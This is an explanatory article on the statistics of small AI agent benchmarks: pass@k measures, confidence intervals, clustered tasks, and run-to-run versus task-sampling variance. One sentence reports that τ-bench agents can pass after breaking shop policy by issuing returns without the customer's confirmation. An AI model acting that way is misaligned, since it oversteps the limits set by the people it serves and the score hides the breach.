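# Single-attempt success rates on small agent benchmarks: sampling error, test-set size and comparisons with proprietary models

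## What a single-attempt success rate is, and how small agent benchmarks are

The single-attempt success rate of an AI agent, or pass@1, is the share of a benchmark's tasks that the agent solves when it gets one try at each. Developers report it when they release a model, and leaderboards use it to rank agents. Most agent benchmarks have only fifty to five hundred tasks, so a score has a sampling error of several percentage points, which is often more than the gap between adjacent agents on a leaderboard.

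OSWorld 2.0, for example, is a set of 108 long computer jobs, such as filing an expense claim from receipts spread over an inbox, a bank account and an old report. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab and its collaborators measured 18.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 13.9% for its predecessor, Opus 4.7, with both models taking one action per step. In tasks, that is 20 against 15. The newer model cost about $76 per task and the older one about $36, so a buyer would like to know whether the five extra tasks mean anything. Would they still be there if XLANG Lab had written a different 108 tasks, or had simply run the same ones again? (Newer models have left both scores behind: the benchmark listing on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page has Claude Opus 5 at 44.3%. The question stays the same.)

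### What happens in one attempt

An agent is a language model together with a scaffold, which some sources call a harness. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its instructions, carries out its tool calls, returns the results, manages the growing context and decides when to stop. A score measures the model and scaffold together. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source software projects. It solved 63.5% of them with one scaffold and 34.9% with another.

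A task is one item of a benchmark. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes one from a simulated online shop. A second language model is instructed to play a customer, Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only the return or the exchange is possible, she will accept whichever saves her the most money. The agent cannot see these instructions. It has the shop's policy and functions for looking up and changing orders, and it has to find out the rest by talking to the customer. When the customer ends the conversation, a grader checks whether the shop's database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent's messages contain two dollar amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The attempt scores 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

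So an hour of work, or several hundred tool calls, is scored as a single 0 or 1. An agent that makes the right return but misquotes one amount gets the same 0 as an agent that does nothing. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may also pass after breaking the policy by issuing the return without the customer's confirmation.

Other benchmarks define and score tasks differently. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a task in Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, as a folder with an instruction, an isolated software environment and a test script. OSWorld 2.0 has about 27 checkpoints per task and counts a task as complete only if every checkpoint passes. It also publishes a partial score, the average credit earned per task, on which the two Opus models score 49.3% and 49.1%. Such close partial scores show that the comparison of completed tasks depends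 heavily on whether a model fully completes a few tasks. The gap in completed tasks could still be real, because finishing a task is a different skill from completing part of it.

A run consists of an agent attempting every task once. The tasks form a held-out test set if nobody used them to train the agent or to choose between versions of it.

Many of the gaps that attract attention are between an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and a proprietary one, available only through its owner's service. According to the Chinese outlet 字母榜 (*K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), the Chinese lab Moonshot announced the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 with a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for the proprietary Claude Opus 5.5. The benchmark has 66 tasks, each worth about 1.5 points, so the gap is less than half a task.

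### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Agents do not behave identically each time, so it makes sense to give an agent several attempts at each task. Three measures summarize the results:

- pass@1 is the probability that one attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks.
- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over tasks.
- pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts succeed, averaged over tasks.

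Suppose the agent makes $m$ attempts at each of $N$ tasks and succeeds $c_i$ times on task $i$. For any $k$ up to $m$, the estimates for task $i$ alone are

$$a_i = 1 - \binom{m-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k} \quad \text{(at least one success)}, \qquad b_i = \binom{c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k} \quad \text{(all successes)}.$$

The estimate of pass@k is the mean of $a_i$ over the $N$ tasks, and that of pass^k is the mean of $b_i$.

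The binomial coefficient $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ of the $m$ recorded attempts. Of these picks, $\binom{m-c_i}{k}$ contain only failures and $\binom{c_i}{k}$ contain only successes. With five attempts and two successes on a task, there are ten possible pairs of attempts. Three pairs contain only failures and one contains only successes, so pass@2 is 0.7 and pass^2 is 0.1.

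For $k = 1$ both formulas collapse to the same thing:

$$\text{pass@}1 = \text{pass}^{\wedge}1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{m}.$$

The estimate of pass@1 is the mean success rate over all tasks and runs. The results form a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each task and a column for each of the $m$ runs. If task $i$ succeeds in $c_i$ runs, its row average is $c_i/m$, and each column average is the score for one run. The mean of the row averages and the mean of the column averages both equal the average of the whole grid. More runs therefore make the estimate steadier without changing the quantity it estimates.

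pass@k came out of code generation. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019 by generating k programs per problem and counting the problem as solved if any of them passed its tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, pointed out that this direct count can have high variance and introduced the estimator above. They also warned against the tempting shortcut $1-(1-\hat p)^k$, where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, because it is biased. In the example with two successes in five, the shortcut gives 0.64 instead of 0.7. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred.

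Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can use a test suite to discard the failures, but not a customer whose booking an agent has ruined. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed. They found that an agent built on GPT-4o solved about 61% of their retail tasks in one attempt, but only about 25% in all eight of eight attempts. If every task were equally hard, the second figure would be about 2% (0.61 to the eighth power), so the agent must succeed almost every time on some tasks and almost never on others.

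Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem. Agent developers have mostly kept the name pass@1, but Bjarnason and colleagues observe that most researchers run the agent only once per task and that papers too rarely state the number of runs. With one run per task ($m = 1$), the score is the number of tasks solved divided by $N$, and it doesn't measure how much results vary between runs. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, a second run of the same agent could differ by several points.

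One run solves a whole number of tasks, so you can sometimes tell from a score whether it could have come from a single run. All six single-action scores in *OSWorld 2.0* fit whole numbers out of 108 tasks (20, 15, 9, 5, 5 and 3). The paper's best result, 20.6% for Opus 4.8 with several tool calls per step, would be 22.2 tasks, so either it averages several runs or some tasks are missing from the count. Terminal-Bench is more careful than most benchmarks about this, and its scores generally average several runs.

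### How many tasks the benchmarks have

The table below gives the size of some benchmarks in current or recent use, and how many points one task adds to a single run's score. The counts for τ-bench, OSWorld 2.0, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science come from the benchmarks' makers, the last two from Terminal-Bench's *Benchmarks* page and the Terminal-Bench-Science site respectively. The rest come from other papers and sites. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the size of MLE-bench, and *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training tool-using agents, gives the size of the telecom domain added in τ²-bench. The count for τ³-bench is from Harbor's *tau3-bench* page (2026), and those for the original OSWorld and Agents' Last Exam are from *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026).

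| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks | One task is worth | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | professional work in 55 subfields | over 1,000 | under 0.1 points | *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing issues in open-source code | 500 | 0.2 | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| τ³-bench, four domains | customer service | 375 | 0.3 | Harbor |
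| OSWorld (original) | short desktop tasks | 369 | 0.3 | *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* |
| τ-bench retail | customer service | 115 | 0.9 | Yao and colleagues |
| τ²-bench telecom | technical support | 114 | 0.9 | *MUA-RL* |
| OSWorld 2.0 | long desktop and web workflows | 108 | 0.9 | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | command-line work | 89 | 1.1 | Terminal-Bench |
| MLE-bench | machine-learning competitions | 75 | 1.3 | Bowyer and colleagues |
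| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | scientific workflows | 70 | 1.4 | Terminal-Bench-Science |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | command-line work | 66 | 1.5 | Snorkel AI |
| τ-bench airline | customer service | 50 | 2.0 | Yao and colleagues |

SWE-bench Verified, the largest of the heavily used benchmarks, has now been retired as a measure of the best models. For some benchmarks, the total number of tasks also overstates the sample behind an individual score. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement, for instance, gives a separate success rate for the new banking domain, which is based only on that domain's tasks, not on all 375. Bowyer and colleagues likewise argue that when a large benchmark is divided into sub-tasks, each needs its own error bar, based on its own sample size.

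### Why they are small

Writing the tasks is slow. For *OSWorld 2.0*, a small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. They learned the software from tutorials, drafted a workflow, prepared the files and wrote the grading code. A second annotator reviewed each draft. Two people then worked through every finished task, and the team had several leading agents attempt it to look for loopholes and for correct solutions that the grader would reject. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than forty times to find instructions that allowed more than one outcome, and they say they chose quality over quantity. The Terminal-Bench team set out to collect 100 tasks for version 3.0 but launched with 74, after work by more than a hundred contributors and reviewers.

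Running the tasks can also be expensive. At $76 per task, one run of Opus 4.8 over OSWorld 2.0 costs about $8,200, and 200 attempts per task, the number Chen and colleagues used for their short programs, would cost about $1.6 million. Snorkel AI lists evaluations on Terminal-Bench 4.0 at $100 to $9,600. But the cost of runs can't be the only reason benchmarks are small. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that ran many agents through common benchmarks, the fifty airline tasks of τ-bench cost between $11 and $180 per agent. Running ten times as many tasks would have been affordable, but somebody would have had to write them.

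Maintenance also tends to shrink a benchmark. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team fixed 19 tasks, added none and removed eight: two that the latest models always solved, two that models refused, two whose solutions were public, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Each removal is sensible, but together they cut the benchmark from 74 tasks to 66. Agents' Last Exam, which has roughly a thousand expert tasks, suggests that a well-staffed project can build a much larger benchmark, but it is the exception in the table.

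### Standard error and confidence interval

The 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0 are a sample of the office work that XLANG Lab could have turned into tasks. Another 108 of the same kind would have given Opus 4.8 a somewhat different score. If the whole study were repeated many times with new tasks each time, the scores would scatter around a true value, the agent's long-run success rate on work of this kind, which can't be observed directly. The standard error is the standard deviation of those scores, or roughly how far a single study's score typically lands from the true value. Halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

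A 95% confidence interval is a range that the evaluator calculates from a single study. If the evaluator repeated the study many times and calculated a range the same way each time, 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. The 95% therefore describes the procedure. Bowyer and colleagues note that people often misread it as the probability that the true value lies in the particular range they have.

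A margin of error also depends on what would change if the benchmark were repeated. The margins on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, such as 64.8% ± 3.1 for Opus 5.5, reflect only the variation between runs on the same 66 tasks. They leave out the variation that would come from choosing a different 66 tasks.

Opus 4.8 solved 20 of the 108 tasks and Opus 4.7 solved 15. The standard errors of their success rates, including the variation expected from drawing a new set of tasks, are about 3.7 and 3.3 percentage points. The 4.6-point gap between the two rates is subject to the error in both.

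## Put an interval around one agent's score

The standard error of 3.7 points for Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0 comes from a formula that needs only the score and the number of tasks. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the agent solves task $i$ and 0 if it fails. On a task picked at random from all the tasks of this kind that somebody could have written, the agent succeeds with probability $p$, its true pass@1. Squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, so the variance of $X_i$ is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. The variances of $n$ independent tasks add up to $np(1-p)$. The score is the number of solved tasks divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

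$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

In practice the evaluator uses the observed score $\hat p$ in place of $p$. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent outcomes is roughly normal, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The usual 95% interval is therefore $\hat p \pm 1.96\,\text{SE}$, which for Opus 4.8 is 18.5% ± 7.3 points, or 11.2% to 25.8%.

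This works even if some tasks are harder than others. An agent might solve one task 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, but the outcome on a randomly picked task is still 1 with probability $p$. For a single run, the formula therefore covers random variation in both which tasks the benchmark contains and whether each attempt succeeds.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes explicit that the formula treats the tasks as a random sample. But benchmark makers write tasks that they can grade and that their annotators know how to do. The interval accounts for chance variation in drawing more tasks like these, but not for bias in which kinds of task were chosen.

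The table gives the number of points on either side of the score for a single run.

| Tasks | 95% half-width at a score of 50% | 95% half-width at a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.9 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 7.8 |
| 200 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| 300 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The interval is widest at a score of 50% and a fifth narrower at 20% or 80%. At 50%, a half-width of one percentage point would require about 9,600 tasks, far more than any benchmark in the previous section has. Comparing two agents that attempted the same tasks requires a different calculation, so overlapping intervals don't settle which agent is better.

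### Scores near 0% and 100%

If an agent solves 48 of 50 tasks, the standard error is 2.8 points and the interval runs from 90.6% to 101.4%, even though a success rate can't exceed 100%. If an agent solves 20 of 20, the standard error is zero and the interval is the single point 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems on a benchmark of 20 tasks from the software company LangChain, in which an agent has to spell strings using 26 tools, each of which types one letter.

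The formula estimates the noise from the observed score, as if that score were the true success rate. An agent with a true success rate of 90% has a 12% chance of solving all 20 tasks, and the formula then gives an interval of zero width around 100%.

The Wilson interval, which E. B. Wilson published in 1927, avoids this by calculating the noise from each candidate value of $p$ instead. It keeps every $p$ for which the observed score is no more than $z = 1.96$ standard errors away:

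$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in $p$, and its two roots are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{n\hat p + z^2/2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p) + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}.$$

For 48 of 50 this gives 86.5% to 98.9%. Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that the formula in effect adds about four imaginary tasks ($z^2 \approx 3.84$), half solved and half failed, which moves the centre of the interval from the score towards 50%. This shift gets smaller as the number of real tasks grows.

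If the agent solves all $n$ tasks, the lower end of the interval simplifies to $n/(n+z^2)$, so 20 of 20 gives an interval of 84% to 100%. If it solves none, the upper end is $z^2/(n+z^2)$, so an agent that fails all 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 in one run could still have a true success rate of up to 5.5%.

A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible does about as well. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the interval is the middle 95% of a Beta$(1+s,\,1+f)$ distribution. For 48 of 50 that is 86.5% to 98.8%, and for 20 of 20 it is 83.9% to 99.9%. If you accept the starting assumption, you can say there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies in this interval, which you can't say of a confidence interval. You might not accept it, since few people think a leading agent is as likely to score 1% as 60%, but it has only the effect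 of one extra success and one extra failure, so it rarely matters with fifty or more tasks.

Python's SciPy library has both:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest, beta
s, n = 48, 50
binomtest(s, n).proportion_ci(0.95, method="wilson")  # 0.865 to 0.989
beta(1 + s, 1 + n - s).interval(0.95)                 # 0.865 to 0.988
```

Papers on agents have begun to use the Wilson interval. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends it for repeated attempts by computer-use agents, and *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses it because many of the rates it reports are close to zero.

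### How often the intervals miss

Impossible intervals are easy to spot, but checking whether ordinary-looking 95% intervals contain the true success rate 95% of the time requires knowing that rate. Bowyer and colleagues therefore used simulated data. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for 80,000 simulated evaluations in total. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

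With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. It did so less often at the smaller test sizes.

The bootstrap failed in the same way. It draws new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and takes the spread of the resampled scores as the uncertainty. For a pass rate it can't add much, because the resampled scores have a variance of exactly $\hat p(1-\hat p)/n$, the same as in the usual formula. If all 20 attempts succeed, every resample also contains 20 successes, so the estimated uncertainty is zero.

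Coverage of the Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to 95% at all four sizes, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one. They advise against the Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, repeated the exercise while building evalstats, a Python package that picks a suitable interval automatically. Half of the test used synthetic data with twelve true success rates from 2% to 98%. For the other half, Arawjo drew small samples from real models' results on large benchmarks and treated the full-benchmark score as the true rate. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals for pass/fail results contained the true value.

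| Tasks | Usual, synthetic | Bootstrap, synthetic | Wilson, synthetic | Usual, real | Bootstrap, real | Wilson, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 93.6% | 95.8% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 95.3% | 96.2% |

The two studies agree that the Wilson interval works at every size and that the usual one is poor below about fifty tasks. They differ a little on how bad things are at 100, and the choice of true success rates probably explains it. Seven of Arawjo's twelve synthetic rates are at most 10% or at least 90%, where the usual interval is weakest. With a true rate of 98% and 15 tasks, for instance, an agent gets a perfect score 74% of the time, and each perfect score produces a zero-width interval that misses. The real benchmarks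 have fewer such extremes. (They are mostly question-answering tests, not agent tasks, but for pass/fail results only the success rate and the number of independent tasks matter here.)

Arawjo strongly advises against using the bootstrap below 100 tasks. For a single pass rate, the real-data columns support this advice at 15 or 30 tasks, but not really at 100.

The usual interval can also be unreliable for middling scores. In Anglin's simulations with fewer than fifty observations, it often contained the true rate only about 92.5% of the time, even when that rate was between 50% and 70%. This coverage also jumped from one sample size to the next, because the number of successes must be a whole number.

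Bowyer and colleagues don't dispute that the usual method is fine when its assumptions hold. They deliberately give no cut-off for how many tasks are enough, because that depends on the case and is hard to say in advance, and because the better intervals take no more work and are no worse on large benchmarks.

That seems right as advice for anyone calculating a new interval. It is a weaker reason to distrust published intervals, because the correction is small at a few hundred tasks. For an agent that solves 270 of 300 tasks, the usual interval is 86.6% to 93.4% and the Wilson interval is 86.1% to 92.9%. Even for Opus 4.8's 20 of 108, switching to Wilson only moves the interval up by about a percentage point, to between 12.3% and 26.9%. Treating related tasks as independent can cause a much larger error.

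### Tasks that come from the same place

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only twelve code repositories. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) lists the counts: 231 from the web framework Django, 75 from SymPy, 44 from Sphinx, 34 from Matplotlib, 32 from scikit-learn, 22 each from Astropy and xarray, 19 from pytest, 10 from Pylint, 8 from Requests, 2 from seaborn and 1 from Flask. An agent that knows Django well has an advantage on all 231 of its tasks. If the benchmark's makers had picked a different web framework, all 231 results could have shifted together.

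Success rates differ between repositories. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a test of whether agents can find and fix bugs on their own, covers 100 repositories. The model Sol 5.6 resolved 46.2% of the bugs in click, a Python library for command-line tools, and none of those in agda or clippy. Some of that spread is due to chance, since a single repository may contribute only a few bugs.

Miller recommends a clustered standard error for such cases. A cluster is a group of related tasks, here a repository. Let $d_i$ be the result on task $i$ (1 or 0) minus the overall score $\bar s$. Then

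$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i\,d_j}.$$

The sum runs over pairs of tasks within the same cluster, counting each pair once. A pair adds to the error if both results fall on the same side of the average, and subtracts from it if they fall on opposite sides. If tasks within a cluster are unrelated, the pairs roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. If they always succeed or fail together, each cluster counts as a single observation. (Repeated attempts at one task also form a cluster, which is why an evaluator can't count five runs of 100 tasks as 500 tasks.)

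Miller compared the two standard errors using results from Anthropic models on three question-answering benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (school maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

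The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones.

These benchmarks all have hundreds of clusters. Agent benchmarks may have ten, and then the formula can mislead. In *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 resolved 27 of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a cheaper subset of SWE-bench: 11 of 17 in Django, 7 of 12 in SymPy, 4 of 6 in scikit-learn, 3 of 4 in Matplotlib, 1 of 4 in Astropy, the only one in xarray, and none of the 6 from pytest, Sphinx, Requests and Pylint. For pass/fail results Miller's formula simplifies to

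$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c (S_c - n_c\bar s)^2},$$

where $S_c$ is the number of tasks solved in repository $c$ and $n_c$ is the number attempted. At the overall rate of 54%, Django would have 9.18 successes. It has 11, a surplus of 1.82. Squaring the ten surpluses and shortfalls and adding them gives 9.34, so the clustered standard error is $\sqrt{9.34}/50$, or 6.1 points.

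The correction lowers the standard error from its ordinary value of 7.0 points, but this isn't good evidence that the clustering is harmless. Django supplies a third of the tasks, so it pulls the overall average towards its own, which makes its surplus look small. If every task came from Django, the surplus and the standard error would both be exactly zero, even though the evaluator would know nothing about other repositories.

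An alternative is to estimate how similar the tasks within a cluster are, using the intra-cluster correlation $\rho$, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. Anglin multiplies the variance by a design effect of $1+\rho(B-1)$, where $B$ is the number of observations per cluster. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives an effective sample size, which replaces $n$ in the Wilson formula. When there are few clusters, Anglin shrinks the effective sample size further by multiplying it by $(1.96/t)^2$, where $t$ is the corresponding value from Student's t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one.

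Anglin tested this on simulated texts by different writers, with a true success rate of 90% and $\rho$ of about 0.1. With 20 writers and about 30 texts each, the closely related Agresti-Coull interval contained the true rate 93.0% of the time with the effective sample size alone and 94.7% with both adjustments. This is useful because Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's clustered intervals also contain the true rate too rarely on small samples. The only method that worked in their clustered simulations was a Bayesian model in which every cluster has its own success rate.

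For clusters as unequal as those in SWE-bench Verified, $B$ should be the size-weighted average $\sum n_c^2/n$. That comes to 129 tasks, compared with a plain average of 42, because most tasks sit in big repositories. The design effect is then $1 + 128.2\rho$. For an agent that solves 350 of the 500 tasks, or 70%, the results are:

| Correlation within a repository ($\rho$) | Standard error (points) | Equivalent number of independent tasks |
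|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 3.1 | 219 |
| 0.05 | 5.6 | 67 |
| 0.10 | 7.6 | 36 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to detect, increases the standard error by half. At 0.05, Anglin's interval with both adjustments runs from about 57% to 81%, whereas the Wilson interval for 500 independent tasks runs from 66% to 74%. The true correlation is unclear. An analysis of variance on the 50 results from *SWE-Team-Bench* gives an estimate of about 0.06, but there are too few results to rule out zero.

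Whether to make the correction depends on what the score is for. Anglin asks whether the data include all the cases where someone will use the system or only a sample of them. A developer who only cares about these twelve repositories can treat them as fixed and use the ordinary interval, but someone who reads the score as a measure of skill at fixing Python code in general needs the correction. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, warn against that broader reading, partly because the five largest repositories supply over 80% of the tasks. With only twelve clusters, it is probably best to report the success rate for each large repository and show how wide the overall interval becomes under a few plausible values of $\rho$.

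Adding tasks from new repositories helps more than adding tasks from the same ones. The SWE-bench site lists a multilingual version with 300 tasks from 42 repositories. If those repositories were equal in size and the correlation were 0.05, the 300 tasks would be worth about 230 independent ones. That is more than three times what the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are worth.

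## Separate variation between runs from variation between tasks

If XLANG Lab ran Opus 4.8 through OSWorld 2.0 ten more times, averaging the scores would remove much of the luck in single attempts. Every run would use the same 108 tasks, though, so the luck in which tasks the benchmark contains would remain. The standard error in the previous section covers both kinds of luck. Separating them shows how much extra runs can help and which margin of error applies to each claim.

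### The two parts of the variance

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the agent solves task $i$ in one attempt, and let $p$ be the average of these probabilities over all tasks of the kind. The outcome of one attempt at task $i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. Averaged over tasks, this is

$$E[p_i(1-p_i)] = p - E[p_i^2] = p - p^2 - \operatorname{Var}(p_i),$$

and rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{task sampling}} + \underbrace{E[p_i(1-p_i)]}_{\text{run to run}}.$$

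This separation is an application of the law of total variance. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls the variation between tasks data noise and the variation between runs prediction noise.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, so its pass@1 is 35%. The total variance is 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.2275. Differences between tasks contribute 0.0675 of that, and variation between runs of the same task contributes 0.16. If the agent instead solved 35% of the tasks every time and the others never, the total would still be 0.2275, but all of it would come from differences between tasks.

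With $n$ tasks and $m$ attempts at each, the standard error of the average score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{E[p_i(1-p_i)]}{m}\right)}.$$

More tasks shrink both parts, but more runs shrink only the second.

Ordinary results are enough to compute the run-to-run part. It equals pass@1 minus pass^2, because $E[p_i^2]$ is pass^2, the probability that two attempts at the same task both succeed. It also equals half the share of tasks that flip between pass and fail from one run to the next.

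### Which part a claim needs

The margin of error for how often an agent solves these 66 tasks only has to include variation between runs, and enough runs can make it arbitrarily small. If the claim is about how good the agent is at this kind of command-line work, the margin must also include variation between tasks.

Suppose an agent behaves identically on every run and solves 50 of 100 tasks (an example adapted from Wang). A second run on the same tasks gives 50 again, so the run-to-run variance is zero. Using a different 100 tasks of the same kind would still typically move the score by about five points.

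Wang criticises the 2026 paper by Merrill and colleagues that introduced Terminal-Bench for using only run-to-run variance in its confidence intervals. The margins of error on Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 4.0 also include only this variance. Opus 5.5 has a success rate of 64.8% on that leaderboard, with a margin of 3.1 points. If differences between tasks accounted for half the variance in its results, the margin for its success rate on similar tasks would be at least 8 points, however many times the agent ran.

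Both conventions are in use. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that do data-driven research, includes only variation between runs in its standard errors. *DeltaScience* (2026), which has 65 scientific tasks and five trials of each, calculates the variance between runs and separately resamples the tasks.

Treating the tasks as fixed can be reasonable. Nobody drew them at random, so the wider population is partly imaginary. Some questions are also about these particular tasks. A developer who runs the same benchmark every night wants to know whether yesterday's update broke something, and a leaderboard reader may only want to know whether the score would repeat. Wang accepts fixed tasks in fewer cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a famous open problem that matters in itself, and argues that most evaluations are meant to measure an underlying ability.

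Picking tasks by hand doesn't remove the uncertainty about other tasks, though. It adds a possible bias, which Milletarì and Kundu point out can't be corrected by more attempts. Benchmark tasks also change, as Terminal-Bench's did between versions 3.0 and 4.0. A run-to-run margin indicates how closely a score would repeat on the same tasks, but most readers will assume it also covers variation between tasks unless the label says otherwise.

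*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) is an extreme case, with hundreds of runs on a single task. Six pairings of agent and model each made 52 attempts to improve the same program for predicting flight delays. Results varied more between identical runs of a typical pairing than between the averages of the six pairings. The repeated runs measured run-to-run variation well, but only for that task. On delays from a later year, the delivered programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting code.

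### Sixty thousand attempts at SWE-bench Verified

Among these studies, Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest measurement of run-to-run variation on an agent benchmark. They tested Qwen3-32B, a general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of it trained further for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. They ran each model in both R2E-Gym, a scaffold that DeepSWE-preview's developers had used in training, and nano-agent, a minimal scaffold that the researchers wrote themselves, so that no model could have trained on it.

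They ran every pairing ten times at the temperature its developers recommend and ten times at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token (a word or part of a word), and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. Running each of the twelve configurations ten times on 500 tasks gives 60,000 attempts. The table gives each configuration's average score in percent and the standard deviation of its ten run scores in percentage points.

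| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

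Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. Two runs would usually differ by less, because ten runs give more chances for an extreme score. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. This supports Bjarnason and colleagues' main warning that an improvement of two or three points, measured with one run of each agent, may be noise.

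#### Temperature 0 does not make runs identical

An agent can behave differently between runs even at temperature 0, which in theory should make it do the same thing every time. Rounding errors depend on how the server's hardware splits up the calculation and which other requests it processes at the same time, and a tiny difference can change which token ranks highest. At temperature 0, the standard deviation was no lower in any of the six pairings and was higher in four. Bjarnason and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, but ten runs measure a standard deviation only roughly, and none of the four increases is large enough on its own to rule out chance, so it is safer to conclude only that the variation persists.

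*WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, also tests variation between runs. It compares a coding model working alone with the same model helped by a simulated user, who steps in only after the first attempt has failed. First-attempt results should therefore match, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one condition and failed in the other, even at temperature 0.

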